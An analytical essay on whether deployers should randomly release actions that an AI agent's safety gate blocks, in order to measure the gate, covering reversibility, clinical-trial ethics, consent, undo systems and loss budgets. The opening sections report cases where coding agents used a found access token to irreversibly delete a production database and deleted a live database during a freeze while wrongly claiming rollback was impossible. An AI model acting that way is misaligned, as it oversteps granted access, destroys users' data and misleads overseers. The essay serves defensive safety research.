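A case from April 2026 shows why the time it takes to undo an action matters. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, and the founder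 said that some rental companies couldn't find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars. The deletion was reversible in the sense that the data came back, but restoring it two days later was too late for anyone who needed a car that morning.

### Misjudged deletions

Before letting any blocked action through, the deployer has to decide which actions are reversible, and the people and agents involved in past incidents have often misjudged this.

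In the PocketOS case, whether the deletion could be undone depended on how the agent sent the command. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it. The agent instead used an access token it had found on the user's machine to send the request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly. The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

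Reading the command would not have shown whether its effects were reversible, because the text doesn't show where the backups are or whether the provider delays deletions. One of the comparison methods in *POLAR* has this weakness. It gives a language model the tool's name and arguments and asks for a one-word answer, "reversible" or "irreversible".

The best-known case involved the opposite mistake, treating a reversible harm as irreversible. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had put the project under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then reported that Replit's rollback function would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack points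 out that Replit's documentation said a rollback also reverses database changes.

This mistake would only have made a holdout too cautious, but it also shows that an agent's answer is weak evidence of what can be recovered. Replit's chief executive responded with changes that included automatically separating development and production databases, to make the agent less likely to reach live data.

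People make these mistakes too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code ran a command in February 2026 to remove duplicate cloud resources. He saw the plan and thought it made sense. But the agent had loaded an older file that described his real infrastructure, so the command destroyed that infrastructure instead, including 2.5 years of students' coursework. The nightly backups he was counting on vanished along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. If he had been sorting flagged actions for a holdout, he would probably have classed this one as safe.

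A gate can judge more accurately which actions are reversible if it has more information. Anthropic now shows its classifier the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, because the same command is harmless when there is nothing to discard. But even a very accurate classifier may not prevent irreversible harm. Suppose 10,000 flagged actions are classified as reversible, but 20 of them, or 0.2%, would destroy something permanently. If each action has a 5% chance of being released, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those 20 will run.

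### Harm that happens anyway

No gate catches everything, so some irreversible actions run even without a holdout. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, where nothing dangerous could run, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, 11 of every 100 such commands would get through, and a holdout that released 1% of the other 89 would add about one more, an increase of 8%. Someone who accepts the 11 might reasonably ask why one more is unacceptable.

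At a release probability of 1%, the experiment would take too long. To get 369 releases, the deployer would need 36,900 flagged database commands. If 4% of those are destructive and the gate catches 89% of all destructive commands, it will miss about 180 others over the same period. The deployer can learn from those without releasing about 15 more for an experiment. The missed commands aren't a random sample, since the gate classified them as safe, but they do show how often backups work and what a lost database costs. The deployer should investigate them first and fix the gate.

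A harder objection is that a gate nobody measures may be badly set, and could do more damage over the years than a short experiment would. A holdout tests only the actions a gate blocks, so it could show that the gate is too strict but not that it is too loose. A gate that is too strict wastes people's time and may drive them to switch it off. This risk is real, since Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, though this was before auto mode became the default. But a deployer can count bypassed sessions without releasing any blocked actions.

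The remaining possible benefit is saving time wasted by mistaken blocks. Losing 15 databases at $1 million each costs $15 million, as much as 750,000 mistaken blocks at $20 each. To break even, the results of the holdout would have to prevent at least that many mistaken blocks on database commands without letting more destructive commands through. Almost no single company could achieve this, so the release probability for irreversible actions should be zero.

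A developer whose gate checks hundreds of millions of actions might eventually let through 750,000 that it would otherwise block, so the number of actions needed doesn't rule out the experiment at every scale. But the benefit would be a few minutes saved for each of a great many users, while 15 of them would lose their databases, perhaps without having agreed to the risk.

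## Is it ethical to withhold a protection in order to measure it?

Even if a deployer releases only actions it can reverse, some people will lose work or money because of a random draw. In the earlier example, the deployer can expect before the first release that about 33 of the 520 will do harm. Doctors face a similar problem when they test a treatment they already believe in, because some patients in the trial go without it. Much of the argument about such trials concerns *equipoise*, or uncertainty about which of two treatments is better.

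### Doctors who already prefer one treatment

Charles Fried, a law professor, introduced the term "equipoise" into research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. He held that a doctor owes "unqualified fidelity to that patient's health" and can't trade one patient's interests for those of future patients. A doctor may therefore leave a patient's treatment to chance only after weighing every benefit and harm by its probability and judging both treatments equally good for that patient.

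Under this rule, few gate operators could run a holdout, since people install a gate because they expect to be better off with it. *Equipoise*, by the philosopher Alex John London (2020), explains why the rule also works badly in medicine. A doctor who weighs all the evidence rarely finds an exact tie, and a successful trial breaks any tie long before its results are statistically significant. The rule does allow a trial when strong evidence already shows that two treatments are equally good, but a trial is least informative then.

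Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, defined *clinical equipoise* as honest disagreement among expert doctors about which treatment is better. The doctor who runs the trial may still firmly prefer one treatment, even for their own family. Freedman argued that competent medicine rests on evidence that convinces colleagues, and that a preference without such evidence is a guess. A patient whose doctor favours one treatment might just as easily have seen an equally good doctor who favours the other.

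Freedman's second condition is that the trial must be able to settle the disagreement. A holdout with 20 releases would probably be too small. Even if all 20 were harmless, up to 14% of the group could still be harmful, so an engineer who distrusted these actions would have little reason to change their mind.

On this view, an operator's belief that the gate works doesn't rule out a holdout, as long as other competent engineers would let the same actions run. It is hard to say how often they would. The Claude Code users who bypassed permission checks may have been tired of prompts rather than convinced that the actions were safe.

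A holdout also differs from Freedman's typical trial. When doctors disagree, patients outside the trial receive one treatment or the other depending on which doctor they see, so cancelling the trial protects nobody. A gate normally blocks the same action for everyone, so a released action runs only because of the holdout. Cancelling the holdout would protect anyone the action would harm.

### Two alternatives to the doctor's duty

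Miller and Brody (2003), in *A critique of clinical equipoise*, argued that medicine should abandon the equipoise requirement because research and treatment are different activities with different ethics. They extended the argument in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007). Everyone agrees that a trial should start from a question nobody can yet answer, but that doesn't rule out giving some participants a treatment that doctors know is inferior. For instance, researchers may not know whether a new antidepressant works better than a placebo, even though effective antidepressants exist. A placebo trial would answer that question while giving some patients less than the best available care.

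Miller and Brody also think that clinical equipoise misdescribes what doctors do. In a double-blind trial, doctors give patients drugs chosen at random and don't know which drug each patient gets. No good doctor would treat patients that way outside a trial. Trials also include scans and biopsies that don't benefit the participant, and uncertainty about which treatment is better can't justify those.

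Miller and Brody would replace equipoise with a rule against exploitation. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* summarizes the rule's two criteria, which are that researchers must not expose participants to excessive risks, and that participants must understand they are volunteering for an experiment rather than receiving care tailored to them. Even a small risk is unjustified if the study is worthless, and no result is valuable enough to make up for an excessive one. Miller and Brody accept some studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, provided the illness goes away by itself or doctors can cure it.

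By that standard, a deployer could release actions that are almost certain to do harm if the harm is minor and repairable and everyone affected has volunteered. The volunteers would have to understand that the deployer may deliberately leave them unprotected, which is awkward to ask of people who turned the gate on so that they could stop watching the agent.

London agrees that the doctor's duty is the wrong starting point. Economists and psychologists run randomized trials too, and whether an experiment is acceptable shouldn't depend on who runs it. He starts instead from the principle that research must treat participants as the equals of the people it will benefit.

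He then separates two kinds of interest. *Basic interests* are the abilities and freedoms that anyone needs to form and carry out a life plan. *Personal interests* belong to a particular plan. Researchers may ask volunteers to give up some personal interests, so a placebo is acceptable in a trial of a baldness treatment. When illness or injury threatens a participant's basic interests, each treatment the participant might receive must be one that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that person.

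London allows some further risks to basic interests, within the limits society accepts for volunteer firefighters and others in similar public service. He also rules out any risk that isn't necessary to get the information. For a gate, that excludes releasing a command to learn something an engineer could learn by inspecting it.

London's version fits a gate best, because a deployer isn't anyone's doctor and most of the harms in a holdout are small. An hour spent restoring a branch affects only personal interests, while a leaked medical history could lead to someone losing their job. Whether a loss affects more than personal interests also depends on who bears it. A missing $1,600 is trivial to a bank but might be a freelancer's rent.

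A low release probability doesn't make London's test easier to pass. He applies the test to trials that give each new patient a better chance of receiving whichever treatment is ahead, much as Manapat's curve makes release less likely as the score rises. Some patients still receive the treatment that is behind, which London accepts as long as some well-informed experts would still recommend it for them. If no such expert would, and a basic interest is at stake, giving it to even one patient in 10,000 fails the test.

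### Is anyone undecided near the threshold?

Equipoise requires a deployer to be undecided about whether to block an action, not just unsure whether the action is harmful. A deployer therefore doesn't satisfy it merely by releasing only actions that score just above the threshold, where harm is uncertain.

Suppose an action has a chance $h$ of causing a loss $L$, and blocking it wastes $c$ if it was harmless. Releasing it instead of blocking it then has a net expected cost of

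$$hL-(1-h)c.$$

This is zero when $h=c/(c+L)$. With $20 for a mistaken block, some invented cases come out as follows:

| Action | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Net expected cost of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch deletion | 1 in 6 | $100 | $0 |
| Branch deletion | 20% | $100 | $4 |
| Branch deletion | 99% | $100 | $98.80 |
| Database command | 50% | $1 million | $499,990 |

Only the first row meets Fried's standard, but the second comes very close. Freedman quotes Paul Meier's suggestion that most people would "forgo a modest expected gain" to learn something of value. Freedman dismisses such proposals as "counsels of desperation", partly because he doubts that enough seriously ill patients would agree. Meier's argument is much more convincing for an expected gain of $4 than for the treatment of a serious illness.

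In the last row, a classifier is almost as unsure as it can be about whether the command is harmful, yet nobody would hesitate to block it. So equipoise holds near the threshold only if the deployer sets the threshold where the expected losses from blocking and releasing are equal, and that point changes with the size of the possible loss. If a gate uses the same threshold score for every command, its borderline cases will include some that no sensible person would release.

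A high score does not always rule out equipoise either. A classifier might give 98 to every command that deletes a whole folder, including the temporary folders that many engineers clear without hesitation. If competent engineers disagree about those commands, clinical equipoise exists despite the score. If none of them would run the commands, the case resembles Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy. Freedman thought testing such a treatment would be unethical because no part of the expert community supports it.

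### Whose uncertainty counts

A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to equipoise because it may only reflect missing information, and a deployer can't create equipoise by choosing not to look for that information. Auto mode's classifier, for example, has to judge the branch deletion without the list of branches, which anyone with access to the repository could check in seconds. Freedman writes that doctors have to seek out information relevant to a patient's treatment, and that deliberately staying ignorant of interim results is like failing to call the laboratory for a test result.

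The operator knows more but has a stake in the answer. A team that built a gate may overrate it, while a sales department that hears complaints about blocked work may underrate it. Fried's test would leave the decision to whichever is in charge.

That leaves independent experts, such as security engineers and database administrators who neither built the gate nor profit from it. London's test requires their judgment about the individual case. They may well doubt that a gate does more good than harm overall, given how little published evidence exists, but if they still agree unanimously that an agent shouldn't email the payroll to a stranger, that email isn't eligible for release.

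No panel can review 12,000 flagged actions a quarter. London mentions a partial solution from medicine, where Kadane built decision models of several experts and used them to determine which treatments were admissible for each patient. A deployer could similarly model how each of several engineers would decide. If these models were all versions of one language model, though, they might share its mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

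Even real experts can agree too soon.

### A trial of a blocking alert

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can cause bleeding. Hospital ordering systems warn about such combinations, but clinicians override many of the warnings. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a stronger measure, a "nearly hard stop" that blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

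According to Penn Medicine, the university's ethics board initially rejected the trial. The board thought the new alert was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave some patients with the existing procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The trial eventually began in August 2006, with 1,981 clinicians assigned at random to the new alert or the existing procedure.

The block changed prescribing a great deal. After 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%), the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The board stopped the trial after about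 six months.

Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom saying that the alert "actually hurt people". Either way, the alert kept necessary drugs from patients, although the board had considered it too good to withhold. If the board's first decision had stood, the hospital might have installed the alert for everyone.

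At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts even without the hard stop, so it prevented roughly 85 more orders. That is about one delayed treatment for every 21 additional orders stopped, though the ratio is rough because there were only four delayed treatments. The published results don't show how many of those 85 orders would have caused a bleed, so we can't tell from them whether the alert did more harm than good. The trial's main measure counted every dropped order as a "desired response", presumably including some that a patient needed. A deployer who counts every block as a success likewise risks counting blocks of actions that were needed.

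The trial strongly supports checking how a gate's blocks affect people, but it gives weaker support for a pass-through holdout. It was stopped because of harm to patients whose orders the alert had blocked. A deployer can check for such harm by following up blocked tasks, without letting any blocked actions through. The control patients also still had the pharmacist to protect them.

### Who can agree

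A user can agree to a holdout on their own files, but a gate also protects people who have never heard of the agent. If a released action emails one patient's test results to another, the first patient could be harmed the most, and nobody asked either patient for consent. The owner of a deleted record and the colleague in the branch example are in the same position.

Sometimes another party can consent on behalf of the person harmed. A company owns its employees' code and may accept the loss of a branch, although an employee still has to rewrite it. But no user or employer can consent for a stranger whose data the agent is about to send out. Consent is therefore hardest to get for actions that reach outside the user's environment, which are among those auto mode is meant to stop.

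People who can agree to the holdout should be asked honestly. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site about trials in ordinary medical care, suggests telling patients that "we don't know if A or B is better" and asking for their help in finding out. Operators who expect their gate to help can't truthfully say that. They would have to tell users what they expect and ask permission to switch the gate off at random. Freedman thought a doctor with a firm preference, based on more than a hunch, could be obliged to disclose it, along with the fact that other experts disagree.

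Disclosure also conflicts somewhat with the need to keep releases unpredictable. A deployer can announce a holdout without revealing which tasks are in it, but an agent or attacker that reads the announcement learns that an action that would normally be blocked may occasionally go through.

### What research rules require

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, normally requires informed consent. An ethics board can waive this only if the study poses no more than *minimal risk*, meaning that the harm people can expect is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine examination. The researchers must also show that they couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver and that the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, they must inform participants afterwards.

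The practicability condition seems easy to meet, because nobody can ask permission from the recipient of an email that an agent has yet to send by mistake. The minimal-risk condition is harder to meet, although a low release probability helps because, unlike London's test, the condition takes probability into account. With a 1% chance of release and a 5% chance of harm, each flagged branch deletion carries a one in 2,000 risk of losing an hour or so of work, which is well within the ordinary risks of office work. If a database command has a 4% chance of being destructive, the same 1% chance of release creates a one in 2,500 risk of losing the company's data, which few boards would call minimal.

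The case for a waiver is also stronger when doctors already use both treatments, according to *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research in severe complicated intra-abdominal sepsis*. The same article cites Gamble on the irony that doctors don't need this kind of consent to use an unvalidated treatment. Deployers are in much the same position, since they can install an untested gate for everyone without asking.

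A company can often avoid these questions because the Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, which usually excludes a company's self-funded tests of its own product. The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to general knowledge, which may not describe a test for internal use. The distinction between research and other testing is also unclear in medicine. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that hospitals may regard tests of small changes to usual care as quality improvement, and that randomizing patients may not by itself turn a test into research.

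*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that social media platforms run randomized tests without asking users, who rarely know about them. University researchers can sometimes do the same. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19*, a team tested vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform in six countries without seeking consent. The University of Texas at Austin's review board approved this because Meta handled every interaction with users and gave the researchers only aggregate figures.

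A holdout deliberately lets through the actions most likely to hurt someone, so it can't be defended as low-risk, as tests that compare two messages usually are. If a hospital would need an ethics board's approval to suspend a safety check at random, a software company has the same reasons to seek independent review, even where no law requires it.

### What people object to

People may object to an experiment even when they don't object to either policy it compares. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Some participants rated a policy that an organization imposed on everyone, others rated an alternative policy, and others rated an experiment that assigned the two at random. In one scenario, a hospital director uses either posters or badges to remind doctors how to prevent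 deadly infections. Participants often approved of each policy but disapproved of the experiment.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, give a simpler explanation for most of these results. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut dessert, but 60% will object to an experiment that might serve them either one, even if none of them dislikes experiments. A fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they like less.

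Each participant in the original studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues simulated pairs of policy ratings. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies and used the correlation between those ratings (0.33) to pair the original ones. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the less acceptable policy 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. Meyer's team replied with an overall comparison in which the experiment averaged 3.31 and the less acceptable policy 3.61.

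In five later preregistered studies, Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer avoided the need for simulated pairs by having the same people judge both the policies and the experiment (*Is randomization repugnant?*, 2020). Many participants disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it. This is good evidence that some aversion to experiments is real, though it doesn't answer every objection.

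Dietvorst and colleagues also argue that some scenarios give readers extra information when they describe an experiment. Only the experiment version has a hospital director who knows about two ways to prevent infections and withholds one from some doctors for no stated reason. They regard this as a flaw in the study, but it fairly describes a holdout, in which the deployer has a protection and withholds it from some people. The arguments on both sides of the dispute therefore suggest that people would object to a holdout, and those objections wouldn't have to be irrational. The scenarios concerned people and organizations, so we can only guess how the public would judge a holdout for an AI agent.

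### Two duties

In slides for a 2019 talk on the same studies, Meyer argues that organizations that impose policies on people who can't easily leave, such as employers and schools, often have an ethical obligation to run experiments to find out what those policies do. *Does equipoise exist for masking children for COVID-19?* applies the idea of equipoise to another protective restriction, and notes that many treatments doctors strongly believed in later failed in randomized trials.

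A gate is a restriction of this kind. The people whose work it interrupts usually had no say in it, and the lost time adds up. In the earlier example, blocking wasted 2,400 hours a quarter, or 48,000 hours over five years. The gate may be worth that, but a deployer who never checks can't justify it to the people losing the time.

The deployer has an opposing duty not to expose people to harm it foresees. Before a holdout starts, the deployer can predict roughly how many people will be harmed, though not which ones. Compensation and a rule for stopping early can reduce the damage, but the deployer still chose to allow it.

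These duties conflict less often than they seem to. A deployer can test a restriction by any adequate method, including following up blocked tasks, and the duty to avoid foreseen harm rules out only some releases. The duties still conflict when the only way to learn what an action would do is to let it run. In those cases, a deployer may reasonably ask informed volunteers to risk spending an hour restoring files to help improve the gate. But if the agent is about to send out the medical records of a stranger who has not agreed to any risk, the deployer should keep that action blocked, even if it never learns whether the block was necessary.

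## What would a tolerable holdout for agent actions look like?

A deployer can accept these limits and still run a small holdout. The deployer would release only actions whose damage it can repair, on systems whose owners have agreed, and would stop when losses reached a limit fixed in advance. Much of this is established practice elsewhere. Payment companies have designs for random release that exclude known fraudsters and keep to a monthly loss budget, and software teams use backups and version control. Using these tools to release an agent's blocked actions is a proposal, and it depends heavily on whether the actions can be reliably undone.

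### Which actions qualify

An action enters the random draw only if the deployer has tested a way to undo that kind of action, and if everything the action affects belongs to the deployer or to a customer who has agreed. A fixed list also excludes messages to outsiders, changes to credentials, disclosure of data, deletions in production, and anything physical. These exclusions aren't decided case by case because people and agents often misjudge what they can reverse.

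*Can You Undo It?* supports most of these exclusions. It counts an action as fully restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state, the agent's operator can write it back without outside help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A disclosure can never meet the last condition. The paper classes changes to credentials and physical objects as hard to recover because undoing them may require a person or an outside process. For actions with a remedy at a known, limited cost, the paper suggests asking a person or using a pre-approved budget, much like the one proposed here.

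Few tools may qualify. The paper's draft ratings cover 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 change something. Only 49 of those, about a quarter, are rated as restorable or as having an affordable remedy, and even that count may be too high. A co-author, with help from an AI system, reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools rated fully restorable, and gave only two tools in the sample that rating. Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about who might see a change.

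The deployer therefore has to test each undo on its own systems, from many starting states. In *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote changes to an agent's own tools and settings, along with instructions for reversing them. To pass, a reversal had to work in at least 19 of the 20 unfamiliar states in each of two sets. In 197 of 600 tasks, the change was useful but the reversal failed.

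A holdout needs a stricter test. An undo that works 20 times out of 20 could still fail up to 14% of the time. If 20 released actions do harm each month, that failure rate would leave nearly three of them unrepaired. After 300 successes in a row, the highest plausible failure rate falls to 1%, or about one failed repair every five months. Both rates assume that the test states resemble the ones the agent will encounter.

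The exclusion list can fail too, because a permitted action may trigger a forbidden one. Editing a configuration file might start an automatic deployment, and saving a document might email everyone who follows it. The deployer can reduce this risk by running the agent with credentials that can't send messages or reach production.

### How undo works, and where it ends

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting language models act first and having people check the results. They argued that an outcome is often easier to judge than a command, provided the user can undo it. Their system can undo an action in two ways. In *reversal*, the model writes a second command to cancel the first, and the system tests the pair on a small imitation of the real database. In *versioning*, the system saves the earlier state and returns to it. Reversal lets other people keep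 working, but the model may write the wrong command. Versioning is more dependable but takes more resources.

For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues limit the possible damage by restricting the agent's access. An assistant asked to send a Slack message gets the credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. Patil and colleagues describe the design but do not measure how often undo succeeds.

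Version control and snapshots can restore a file exactly, but doing so can erase later work. In tests for *Can You Undo It?*, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the snapshot erased the later work in all eight cases. A method that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

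Databases group changes into *transactions*, which either take effect completely or not at all. The software can cancel a transaction before committing it, but after that the deployer needs a backup or a copy of the changed rows to undo it. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automatically saves the affected rows in the same transaction as the agent's change. It also takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and rejects any remote request it has no way to reverse. It added only 1% to 3% to the time agents took to finish administrative tasks. But the prototype's remote undo works only for SQL databases and assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. The evaluation measures speed and task performance but doesn't report how often undo succeeds.

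Delayed sending keeps an action's effects inside the system until a person or software has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox while software reviews the whole task. In the paper's test, the system stopped all 45 risky workflows before a forbidden effect got out, compared with 14 for defenses adapted from existing ones. Agents also resumed correctly after a rollback in all 15 checks. However, a rollback can't retrieve a message once the outbox has released it.

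Delaying an agent's actions is a good safeguard but a poor way to run a holdout. An unsent email does no harm, but it also can't show how its recipient would have responded. An uncommitted database transaction shows which rows would be deleted, but not who would have missed them. The more completely an undo method hides an action's effects, the less we can learn from releasing the action. A holdout needs actions that take effect and that someone can correct afterwards, which is riskier than delaying them.

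That often means a *compensating action*, which offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs an agent's actions and compensates for them in reverse order, without relying on the model to work out how. Some actions can't be compensated for, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes identifying these in advance and requiring explicit authorization for each.

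Compensation also gets harder as other work builds on the action. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one task may change local files, a database and a web service, which each keep versions differently, and that undoing one agent's work must not undo another's. *DART* (2026) handles part of this by refusing to roll back a step once a later, completed step has used its output. An undo that works a minute after a release may therefore fail a month later. If the deployer plans to watch each release for 30 days, it should test the undo after 30 days of normal use.

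### How often recovery succeeds

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works but no measurements of recovery. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS, a 2025 system that repairs cloud services and can roll back its own failed fixes, succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks. But that figure compares how often the agents fixed the original fault, so a deployer can't use it as a success rate for undo.

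*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing recovery from one common fault, in which a server makes a change but the connection drops before it can confirm. Agents running on two small open-weight models completed the tasks in 83.5% of trials without the fault. When the researchers repeated those successful trials with the fault, the agents recovered in 46.7%. Agents that simply tried again made the change twice in 53.3% of all their trials. Later tests with commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

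The remedy was largely on the server. In three of the 12 workflows, the server could recognize a repeated request by its key, and agents that used such keys always recovered. The same fault could occur when the deployer's software undoes an action in a holdout. If the software sends a refund and gets no reply, it should check the account before sending another. It also shouldn't ask the agent that caused the damage to repair it unsupervised.

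### Caps and an automatic stop

The deployer next sets a maximum loss for each action, say $2,000. To enforce this cap, it has to add up the costs of the worst plausible repair, including restoring everything the action can reach, redoing work since the last backup, and paying anyone who had to wait. If the total exceeds $2,000, the action isn't eligible. If the estimate leaves something out, the loss can still exceed the cap, and the log should then show the real loss rather than $2,000.

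A cumulative budget limits total losses, but the deployer often learns of a loss only after it has made more releases. To guarantee that it stays within a $10,000 budget, a deployer must set aside $2,000 for each release whose outcome it doesn't yet know, so it can have only five such releases at a time. If it watches each one for 30 days, it can make about five releases a month, which is too few to learn much.

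At 200 releases a month, up to $400,000 is at risk, even if the expected loss is a few thousand dollars, so the budget can't guarantee a cap on losses in a holdout of useful size. A workable compromise is to set aside the expected loss for each open release and stop releasing actions when that reserve plus the known losses reaches $10,000. The deployer should be able to afford an overrun.

Some events should stop the holdout however much money is left, such as a failed undo, a loss above the cap, or harm to someone who hadn't agreed to take part. Software should trigger the stop, because a person who wants the results has a reason to wait for one more release. The software should also block every flagged action if it can't read the running total.

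Stopping early slightly inflates the estimated harm rate, because a holdout is more likely to stop just after a run of bad luck. If it stops at the 20th harm, after 120 releases, the simple rate is 20/120, or 16.7%. For a holdout that always stops at a fixed number of harms, leaving out the last release removes the bias and gives 19/119, or 16.0%. A stop based on dollars has no simple correction. After any stop, the release probability is zero, so the results describe only the part of the month before the stop.

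### What to record

For each eligible action, the log should record the release probability, the reason for the flag, the state before and after, the outcome and the cost of repair. The probability is needed for weighting. The reason lets the deployer evaluate one rule at a time, as Li and colleagues do with fraud rules. The saved states help investigators separate damage the release caused from damage that was already there. Repair costs should include the time of the people who lost work and of the engineer who restored it.

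Zhao and colleagues prove that a larger sample can't make up for a field missing from the logs used to assess a change to a gate. If two runs look identical in the log but would count differently in the analysis, more runs of the same kind won't separate them. The deployer therefore has to decide before the holdout starts what it wants to calculate. Zhao and colleagues also advise logging how the provider serves the model, because processing several requests together can change its output.

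Detailed records also create a risk, since saved states may contain passwords or customer data. The deployer should restrict access to saved states and delete them when it no longer needs them for repair or analysis.

### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is self-insurance, in which the deployer sets aside the $10,000 and pays for any damage from it. This makes sense for frequent, small losses, because an insurer would normally charge the expected loss plus its own costs. Insurance would be more useful for a rare, expensive mistake, such as releasing an action that turns out to be irreversible.

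Insurers have started to sell cover for AI agents. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced an insurance policy linked to AIUC-1, a standard auditors can use to assess an agent's safety and reliability. The reinsurer Munich Re also insures AI systems. Citing its work, Zhao and colleagues say that a technical review determines whether an insurer will cover a system and at what price. A holdout's results could help with such a review.

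Losses from the holdout itself are harder to insure. The standard US policy for general business liability excludes damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". If each release has a 10% chance of harm, the deployer doesn't expect any particular one to go wrong. But the chance that none of 200 releases causes harm is less than one in a billion, and the deployer has budgeted for about 20 harms. An insurer could use that budget as evidence that the deployer expected the damage. Courts use different tests for what an insured expected, so the result might depend on whether a court considers the single release or the whole program.

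That policy is a poor fit anyway, because it covers harm to other people rather than damage to the deployer's own files, and it generally doesn't treat electronic data as property. Cyber and agent insurance policies have their own wording. The deployer should describe the holdout to its insurer and get written confirmation of cover before the first release. If the deployer doesn't disclose the holdout, the insurer may later argue that it concealed a risk it had chosen to take.

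Even full insurance wouldn't replace consent. In law, a *liability rule* lets others override a right if they pay for the damage, while a *property rule* requires the owner's permission. A deployer that released actions on strangers' files as part of a holdout and paid for the damage would put those files under a liability rule without asking their owners. The deployer would also set the compensation, and some victims would never discover the loss or learn that they could claim.

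People accept payment after accidents, when there was usually no chance to ask them first, but a deployer planning a holdout can ask its customers beforehand. It should tell them what kinds of action it may release, the most it expects one to cost, how they will be paid, and how to leave the holdout. Customers shouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault to be paid.

### A $10,000 month

Here is an invented month for a deployer that meets all these conditions:

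| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Eligible flagged actions | 4,000 |
| Release probability | 5% |
| Expected releases | 200 |
| Harmful releases, at a 10% harm rate | 20 |
| Average repair cost | $300 |
| Expected total cost | $6,000 |
| Maximum loss per action | $2,000 |
| Monthly budget | $10,000 |

The remaining $4,000 allows for bad luck. If individual repair costs have a standard deviation of $400, the standard deviation of the total is about $2,200, so the deployer has roughly a one in 25 chance of going over budget. Releasing 10% of the actions would double the expected cost to $12,000, and the holdout would probably stop before the end of the month.

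With 20 harms in 200 releases, the 95% interval for the harm rate is

$$0.10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90}{200}},$$

or roughly 6% to 14%. Between about 240 and 560 of the 4,000 actions would therefore have done harm if they had all run. At $300 each, the best estimate of 400 comes to $120,000 in repairs.

If each mistaken block wastes $20 of staff time, blocking all 4,000 actions would waste $72,000 on the 3,600 harmless ones. Blocking all 4,000 still appears to save a net $48,000 a month, but this estimate is uncertain because it depends on the average cost of just 20 repairs as well as on the harm rate. With the same $400 standard deviation, the 95% interval runs from a net loss of about $40,000 to a net saving of about $136,000, so one month of data isn't enough to show that the blocks are worthwhile. If these figures held, the deployer would need about 670 releases, or between three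 and four months, before the interval excluded zero.

The calculation treats the 200 releases as independent. If one random draw applies to a whole task, each task has four flagged actions, and the outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the harm rate widens to about 3% to 17%.

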